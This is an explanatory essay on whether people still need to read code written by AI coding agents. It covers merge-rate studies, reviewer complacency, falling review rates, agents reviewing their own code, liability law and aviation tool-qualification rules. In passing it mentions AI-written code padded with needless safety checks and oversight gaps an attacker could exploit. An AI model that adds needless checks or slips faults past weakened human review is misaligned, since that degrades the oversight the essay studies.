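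METR's figure of one half already allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is faulty, because it may only mean that two competent reviewers have different standards. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50 percent.

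The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better even without them.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark meant to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how that version is graded. An agent gets a real problem from an open-source project, and its patch has to pass tests that the agent has not seen. The patch also has to meet criteria that maintainers wrote, covering its behavior, whether it damages existing features, how clean it is, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

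Models score much lower on FrontierCode than on benchmarks that only run tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent on FrontierCode in June and 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which also uses real problems from public projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and 69.2 percent. FrontierCode's problems are probably also harder, so its stricter grading may explain only part of the gap. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The two versions differ, so the rise from 29.3 percent is not an exact measure of progress. But on hard problems, even the top-scoring model in that comparison falls short of a maintainer's standard about half the time.

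The criteria may also reduce the number of reviewers needed. Maintainers write them once for each problem, and the same list applies to every patch that any agent submits. A team could do this with its own standards, as the OpenAI team did when it turned some of its preferences into automatic checks. This works for objections people can foresee, but not for faults that a reviewer notices only on seeing the code.

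### How reviewers change with practice

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less and less, which psychologists call automation complacency. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents in open-source projects. Together they had written 11,429 reviews over seven months. In the first tenth of their reviews, these people approved the change 27.9 percent of the time and left about one comment per review on specific lines. In the last tenth, they approved 42.4 percent and left 0.79 comments. (A review can also end with comments and no decision, so they did not reject all the others.)

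In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell during those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), still finds the effect of experience after allowing for the date and size of each change.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers became careless. The agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues favor habituation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than longer reading. Researchers could test the two explanations by inserting known faults into the changes and checking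 whether experienced reviewers miss more of them than new reviewers do.

Reviewers may also lose some of the skill they need. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library came out worse at reading code and debugging than those who didn't. The paper also cites an older experiment in which people checked a machine's work more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision, so a team can partly influence how much its reviewers catch.

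### How much reading still happens

The most detailed independent figures come from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without one stayed at around 50 percent. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

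A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures do not show how many changes went unread. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, the typical reviewer wrote no more reviews with comments, and nearly all the extra pull requests were approved without comment.

The drop in human review did the company no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is the closest thing so far to evidence on what a firm loses when people read less code, and it suggests that the missing reviews had not been preventing many faults serious enough to make developers undo a change. But AI reviewers took over at the same time and may have caught what people no longer did, so the results do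 not show that human review was useless. He and his colleagues also point out that their measures can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

Estimates of how often people review agents' code in open-source projects depend on what researchers count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and 84 percent had no visible human involvement, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests. More than half of those by agents had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for changes by people.

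Whether this is good for oversight depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The figure for changes by people was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes get less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer. Both choices are defensible, since the developer did not write the code but did ask for it and presumably wants it merged.

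When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to rush it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than human-written changes of the same size to get from the first human review to merging. So even a single company can have both cursory approvals and slow, careful reviews.

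Surveys give more alarming numbers, but their sponsors usually benefit from raising concern. Talent500's *Why Developers Don’t Trust AI Code* reports that 96 percent of the developers in Sonar's survey do not believe AI-generated code is fully correct, while only 48 percent always check it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code. The 48 percent would also exclude developers who skip checking only the most trivial changes.

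LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47 percent said their organizations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14 percent had clear standards for reviewing them that everyone applied. A team can ship AI-generated code after reading every line of it, so the TechRadar headline *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) doesn't show that teams are skipping review.

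AI does not yet look able to fully replace human reviewers in public projects. Across 3,109 pull requests by agents, projects merged 68.4 percent of those reviewed only by people and 45.2 percent of those reviewed only by AI, according to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026). People may choose to review the more promising changes, so the gap does not measure who catches more faults. The quality of the AI's comments is better evidence. In about 60 percent of 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after an AI-only review, at most 30 percent of the feedback was useful.

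### Checking the program in plain English

If reading code is slow and many people can't do it, a tool could give them something easier to read. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) starts with a study of about 400 bugs in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two programmers examined each bug and judged that a person who didn't know Python could have recognized 82 to 83 percent of them from an exact English description of the program. Almost half of these recognizable bugs came from requests that had left something open. Most of the bugs that did not show up in the English description involved details of Python and its libraries.

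The method has a model write the program in Python and then translates it into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, because a model asked for a summary might describe what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does. For the shop, the translation might read "if total is greater than 100, set total to total × 0.9". A model then compares each part of the request with the matching lines of English and turns possible mismatches into questions for the user, such as whether an order of exactly 100 should get the discount. The user answers, the model repairs the code, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a checking tool searches every possible run up to a certain length for misused library functions and violations of the properties the user has confirmed.

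Yuan and colleagues tested this method on 1,140 general programming tasks and tasks from 30 finance papers. The share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the model and the kind of task. The method did better than TiCoder, which shows users possible tests, and two other methods that involve the user.

In these large tests, however, another language model played the user, and it could see the correct program. A real shop owner may never have considered an order of exactly 100. The researchers also ran a small study with eight people, half of them with little programming experience, on eight tasks the model had initially failed. On the longer tasks, participants got more programs right for the time they spent when they answered questions than when they used most of the other methods. On short tasks, the questions mainly slowed them down.

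The number of questions is a problem. With GPT-5.4, the system generated about nine per general task, and about a third led to no change in the code. It generated 86 per finance task, and almost half led to no change. Someone who answers 86 questions about one program is doing a full review, although in a language they can read. The method also cannot generate questions about anything missing from both the request and the program, such as a discount the owner forgot to describe.

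### When reading pays for itself

Whether a person should read a particular change is partly a question of cost. Let

- *p* be the chance that the change contains a serious defect that all the other checks miss
- *d* be the chance that a reader finds it
- *L* be the loss that the defect would otherwise cause
- *c* be the cost of reading, including any delay.

Reading prevents a loss of *L* only if there is such a defect and the reader finds it, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It pays when

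*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 30 percent. If the defect would cost $50,000, perhaps because it exposes customers' payment details, reviewing the change is worth up to $150. If the defect would cost $500, because 50 customers each pay $10 too much before anyone notices, reviewing the change is worth up to $1.50.

For comparison, the median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied had grown to 61 lines by April 2026. At 300 lines an hour, an engineer who costs $100 an hour would read it in about 12 minutes, at a cost of about $20. The $1.50 would pay for less than a minute of the engineer's time. With the same *p* and *d*, reading the pull request is worth the cost if a serious defect would cost more than about $6,700.

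Teams usually know only one of the four terms, *c*, at all well. Twill had one urgent defect repair in a month with 931 merged changes, which suggests that *p* is about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the $50,000 loss would justify only $15 of reading, less than the cost of reading a typical change. But counting urgent repairs leaves out unnoticed faults, the ones a reader would be there to find, and most teams don't count even the urgent repairs.

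The value of *d* is no better known. Developers in the 2013 experiment found about a third of the security flaws, but *d* is the chance of finding a defect that the tests and any AI reviewer have already missed. Such defects may be unusually hard for people to see too. An automatic reviewer like Anthropic's lowers *p*, and if it removes the easy faults first, it also lowers *d*. For attacks that exploit a compiler bug, *d* is close to zero because the source code is correct. It is also close to zero when a reviewer clicks "approve" without looking. That takes almost no time, but the rest of the team may believe that somebody has checked the change.

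An average value of *L* is a poor guide when one loss could ruin the business, so a small shop may sensibly pay more than the rule allows to avoid a leak it could not survive. *p* is also not a stable frequency if someone is hiding faults on purpose, because an attacker who knows that a team never reads changes to its documentation scripts will put the back door there.

Reading code can also be worthwhile when there is no defect to find. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a developer who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, argues that review within a team should mainly get people to agree on how the system ought to work. When a colleague submits AI-written code full of needless safety checks, ezyang could have an AI remove them, but the purpose of commenting is to help the colleague see that they are needless. This benefit is hard to measure, but a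 team can weigh it against *c*.

To lower *c*, the same developer, ezyang, advises people who want to understand every line to direct the AI closely while it writes, and to make it justify or redo whatever seems odd (*Read Less, Steer More*). Code written this way takes much less effort to read afterwards. Directing the AI closely also gives up part of the speed that makes agents attractive, so it suits the changes the rule picks out, where a mistake would do a lot of damage.

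A team can also apply the rule to parts of a change. In a 2,000-line update to the shop, perhaps 20 lines decide what customers pay. Reading those lines takes about four minutes, and mistakes in them may account for most of the money the shop could lose from the update.

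## Who answers for code that nobody read

Seemann thinks blame would remain a problem even if faults became so rare that finding them no longer justified reviewing the code. He imagines a company whose AI-driven process lets through fewer defects than any human team. Some defects would still reach users, and when one does serious harm, somebody will take the blame.

### Blame after a rare failure

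Seemann separates errors that people can put right from errors they can't. If the shop applies a discount wrongly, it can apologize and refund the customer, but NASA couldn't recover the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that cost $327.6 million and was lost to a software error. Nobody broke a law, but Seemann expects that somebody would still face consequences for a failure like that, fairly or not, and at worst be fired. Colleagues could identify who wrote the faulty part when people wrote the code, but if a model wrote it, he expects the blame to fall on whoever approved the release.

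In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), a post on his ploeh blog, Seemann warns developers that their managers will not take the blame for them. He thinks the AI companies won't either, because they will say they never meant people to use their models unsupervised. To show how serious the consequences can be, he cites James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison for his part in the company's emissions scandal. Liang's case shows that working for a large company doesn't protect an engineer from prison. But Volkswagen deceived regulators on purpose, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who approved unread code in good faith.

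A Stanford Law School article argues that existing rules don't settle who would be responsible if a security product from a company like StrongDM failed because of an error that no person ever saw. The engineers who designed the process, the AI company whose model wrote the code and the company that sold the product could each be responsible.

It also describes a problem for customers. If they ask how the vendor built the software, a truthful vendor would have to answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it, and its score was high enough. No industry standard sets the score an auditor should require. Vendors sell such software under the same "AS IS" terms they have used for decades. They could instead offer a warranty tied to their test results, but nobody has done so, partly because insurers have no way to price the risk.

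### Signing without reading

People often answer for things they haven't examined. The head of a car company is responsible for the brakes without checking the drawings, and shop owners answer to their customers for software they couldn't read. Balić applies this to AI-written code in a blog post and wants a program's operator to be liable for what it does, whoever wrote it. Operators would support their decisions with signed attestations, which are tamper-evident records of how someone built and tested a program. They would also monitor the running program and use property tests, which check on many inputs that a general rule holds, such as that no customer pays more than the full price.

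Seemann's argument doesn't rule this out. It shows that a company needs someone to answer for each release, but the judge he imagines asks the developer only about signing off on the release, not about reading the code. Whoever signs needs good reasons to believe the program is safe, and reading the code is one way to get them.

Holding someone responsible for a program they don't understand has its own problems, though. Stanford Law School's main worry is that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. The person who signed may also have had little chance to prevent the failure. Seemann compares this to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the Danish traffic authority approved in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible. Someone who approves hundreds of unread changes a month is in a similar position, and Seemann expects many people to take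 the risk anyway.

### How aviation leaves generated code unread

For years, aircraft makers have had detailed rules about when they may leave generated code unread. DO-178C is the main guidance for approving software on aircraft, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools used to produce and check it. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts both as one way to meet its requirements.

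Some makers of flight control software, for example, use a code generator called SCADE Suite KCG. Engineers describe a control system as a diagram in a formal language called Scade, and KCG turns the diagram into C code. An ordinary compiler then produces the machine code. Ansys, the tool's maker, describes the approval process in *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023).

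The first step is to work out what harm an error in the tool could do. DO-178C has three criteria for this:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could miss an error, if the team also uses their results to justify dropping some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error but replace only the check they perform.

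The criterion and the software's own level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would do little harm. The FAA gives these levels, with TQL-1 the strictest:

| Tool criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
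| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

KCG's output becomes part of the software, so for a level A system it needs TQL-1.

Next, the tool's maker has to supply evidence. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) explains that the written requirements for a code generator must define every rule it uses to translate its input. Reviewers check that the rules are correct, and tests check that the tool follows them. The requirements must also list the ways the tool can fail and how it should respond to avoid producing wrong code. Pothon estimates that this work takes about as much effort as the aircraft software.

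Ansys gives its customers a definition of the Scade language, a record of the exact version of KCG, and a list of its unresolved defects. Authorities can also inspect KCG's source code and tests. Even then, the approval applies only to one project, and another project can reuse the evidence unchanged only if it uses the same version of KCG.

In return, engineers no longer have to check that the generated C matches the design and follows the coding standards. Several other checks remain. They have to:

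- review the diagrams against the requirements, and simulate them
- confirm that KCG reported no errors
- review the places where generated code connects to handwritten code
- check running time, memory use and possible overflows
- test the compiled program on the aircraft's own hardware.

Customers also have to check the C compiler, which KCG's qualification doesn't cover. Ansys supplies a set of C samples that together contain every basic construct KCG can generate, along with inputs and expected results. Customers compile the samples with their own compiler and settings and run them on the processor they plan to use. They must also confirm that their real program is no more complex than the samples, because a compiler that handles shallow nesting correctly might still fail on deeper nesting.

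If the shop's discount were a Scade diagram, nobody would need to look for the `>` in the C code, but somebody would still have to check the same rule in the diagram. Ansys describes this model review as similar to code review. People in aviation have therefore switched from reading the generated code to reading a description that is easier to follow, much as programmers began to read FORTRAN instead of machine code.

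Pothon also describes how a team can use experience to justify dropping a check. The team first qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5, the least demanding level, and keeps records while using it. If the records show that some other check never finds an error, the team can propose dropping that check. Software companies could use the same method to decide when to stop human review, but they would first have to record what their reviewers find and whether anything else would have caught it.

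### The rule for cars

The automotive standard ISO 26262 puts more weight on what happens after a tool makes a mistake. *Tool Qualification Evidence Generation for Aviation and Automotive* lists the standard's two ratings. Tool impact is whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error, and tool error detection is how likely the team is to notice the error. If the team would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification, however unreliable it is.

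DO-178C leads to much the same result in aviation, because it requires a tool to be qualified only when nobody verifies its output. In principle, a company could already use a language model to write code for brakes or flight controls, as long as it checked the code as thoroughly as code written by hand. The company would have to qualify the model before relying on it in place of any of those checks.

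### Whether a language model could qualify

A coding agent that writes flight software would fall under Criterion 1, as KCG does. It would do well on some requirements and badly on others.

A company can use a fixed version of a model, either by keeping a copy of one whose weights are public or by agreeing with a provider that the model will not change. But it would have to assess the effects of every upgrade, which is a serious drawback when much better models appear every few months.

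A language model that writes code can also be made to give the same output for the same input, though it then runs somewhat slower. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation standards, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but for these models that is probably the easiest of the problems to solve.

A defined input is much harder to provide. Scade's reference manual gives every diagram one meaning, while a plain-language request such as "orders over 100" has at least two. A company could restrict the model to requests in a formal language, but even then nobody could write down the rules by which the model turns a request into code.

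The model's failure modes are also poorly known. KCG generates no code from an incorrect diagram, and Ansys can list KCG's known defects. A language model that misunderstands a request usually writes a program anyway, which may look as good as a correct one. Researchers can describe common kinds of mistakes but can't predict which requests will cause them.

The formal requirements for an AI reviewer would be lower. If it replaced only one check, it would fall under Criterion 3 and need TQL-5, which requires no evidence from the tool's maker. The company using it would have to state exactly what the reviewer should detect, show that it does so in normal use, and examine its known problems. An AI reviewer might manage this for a narrow task such as enforcing coding standards. Showing that it can find every kind of mistake a human reviewer is supposed to find would be much harder.

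A more promising option is to leave the model unqualified and use a qualified tool to check what it writes. Pothon explains that the checker must then cover everything people would otherwise have verified, and that a single mistake must not affect both tools. Separate development teams or different technical methods can help prevent such shared mistakes. A proof checker fits these conditions well for any property specified formally, while a second language model trained on much the same data would not.

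### What regulators have said about AI tools

Most statements by aviation regulators concern AI that runs on an aircraft or assists its crew, which is a different problem from AI that writes ordinary software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data and leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers other techniques and more advanced automation, and took comments until August 12.

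In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) comes closest to addressing unread code. It writes that AI tools may need no qualification if people verify their outputs "fully and independently". An organization that relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the existing rule for other tools, so EASA neither forbids AI-written code nor exempts it. The paper sets out an approach and isn't binding.

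More specific standards are being developed. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It gives the end of 2026 as the date for ED-324/ARP6983, a joint aviation standard on AI, which is a year later than EUROCAE had planned.

### Who pays when software does harm

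In the European Union, a company will soon be liable for many kinds of harm whether or not anyone read its code. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It holds manufacturers liable, including any company that sells a product under its own name. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers too.

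Directive (EU) 2024/2853 was originally set to apply to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered those placed on the market before that date. A product launched on December 9 would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this in May 2026 by changing the 9 to an 8. The error is the same as writing `>` instead of `>=` in code, and presumably many careful people had read the text before publication without catching it.

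An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. So a company is liable if a dangerous defect in its product causes damage, and owes no compensation if the product is safe, however much of the code it reviewed.

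Reading the code can still matter in court. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. In either case, the company may try to prove otherwise, and records of tests, proofs or reviews would help it.

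A company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. A company that did not read its code could therefore hardly rely on this defense if an ordinary reviewer would have noticed the defect.

A company also can't avoid liability through its contracts, because "AS IS" terms have no effect on an injured person's rights under the directive. This makes the contractual gap that Stanford Law School describes smaller in Europe, at least for the harms the directive covers. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used only for work or data used for work. A customer who pays 100 instead of 90 would need another legal basis for a claim, such as the shop's contract with its customers. The directive also exempts free and open-source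 software that people develop or supply outside a business.

It is less clear whether the AI company would share liability for code its model wrote for someone else. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product. A court would have to decide whether generated code is such a component and, if so, who manufactured it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, according to DEV Community, so that proposal will not settle the question.

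US law is less settled. A Stanford Law School article lists product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties as the usual ways to hold software makers responsible, and argues that none was designed for software that nobody reviewed. It cites no US case or rule that depends on whether a person read AI-written code.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Some open-source projects have stricter rules than the law. The LLVM compiler project lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is "fully accountable" for the change, and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and AI reviewers that post comments no person has checked. The one exception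 so far is a bot that maintains some of the project's build files.

LLVM's maintainers insist on reading what an AI writes, even though hardly anyone reads their compiler's output. Their stated reason is more about time than blame. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that low-quality AI-assisted submissions increased during 2025. Producing such a change takes the sender almost no effort, while checking it takes a volunteer an hour or more. The policy requires the sender to do some of that checking first.

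An earlier draft of LLVM's policy borrowed heavily from that of Fedora, a Linux distribution. It's FOSS reports that LLVM replaced the draft's vague phrases about "owning the contribution" with an explicit duty to review the contribution and answer questions about it. Someone could own a change in Fedora's sense by testing it thoroughly and promising to fix any problems, but LLVM's rule would also require them to read it. Balić proposes something close to ownership in Fedora's sense.

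The QEMU project, which develops a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, decided in 2025 to decline AI-generated code, mainly because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their work and the copyright status of such code was uncertain. Reading the code wouldn't remove that objection. Reviewing LLVM's policy in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kant (2025) called QEMU's "much stricter" but pointed out that it has a section on exceptions.

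LLVM's policy also gives an example of a good AI-assisted contribution, a change that came with a proof from Alive2, a translation validation tool. The policy calls the proof a "strong signal of value and correctness". The proof can save the maintainers much of the work of checking the change, but the contributor still has to read the change.
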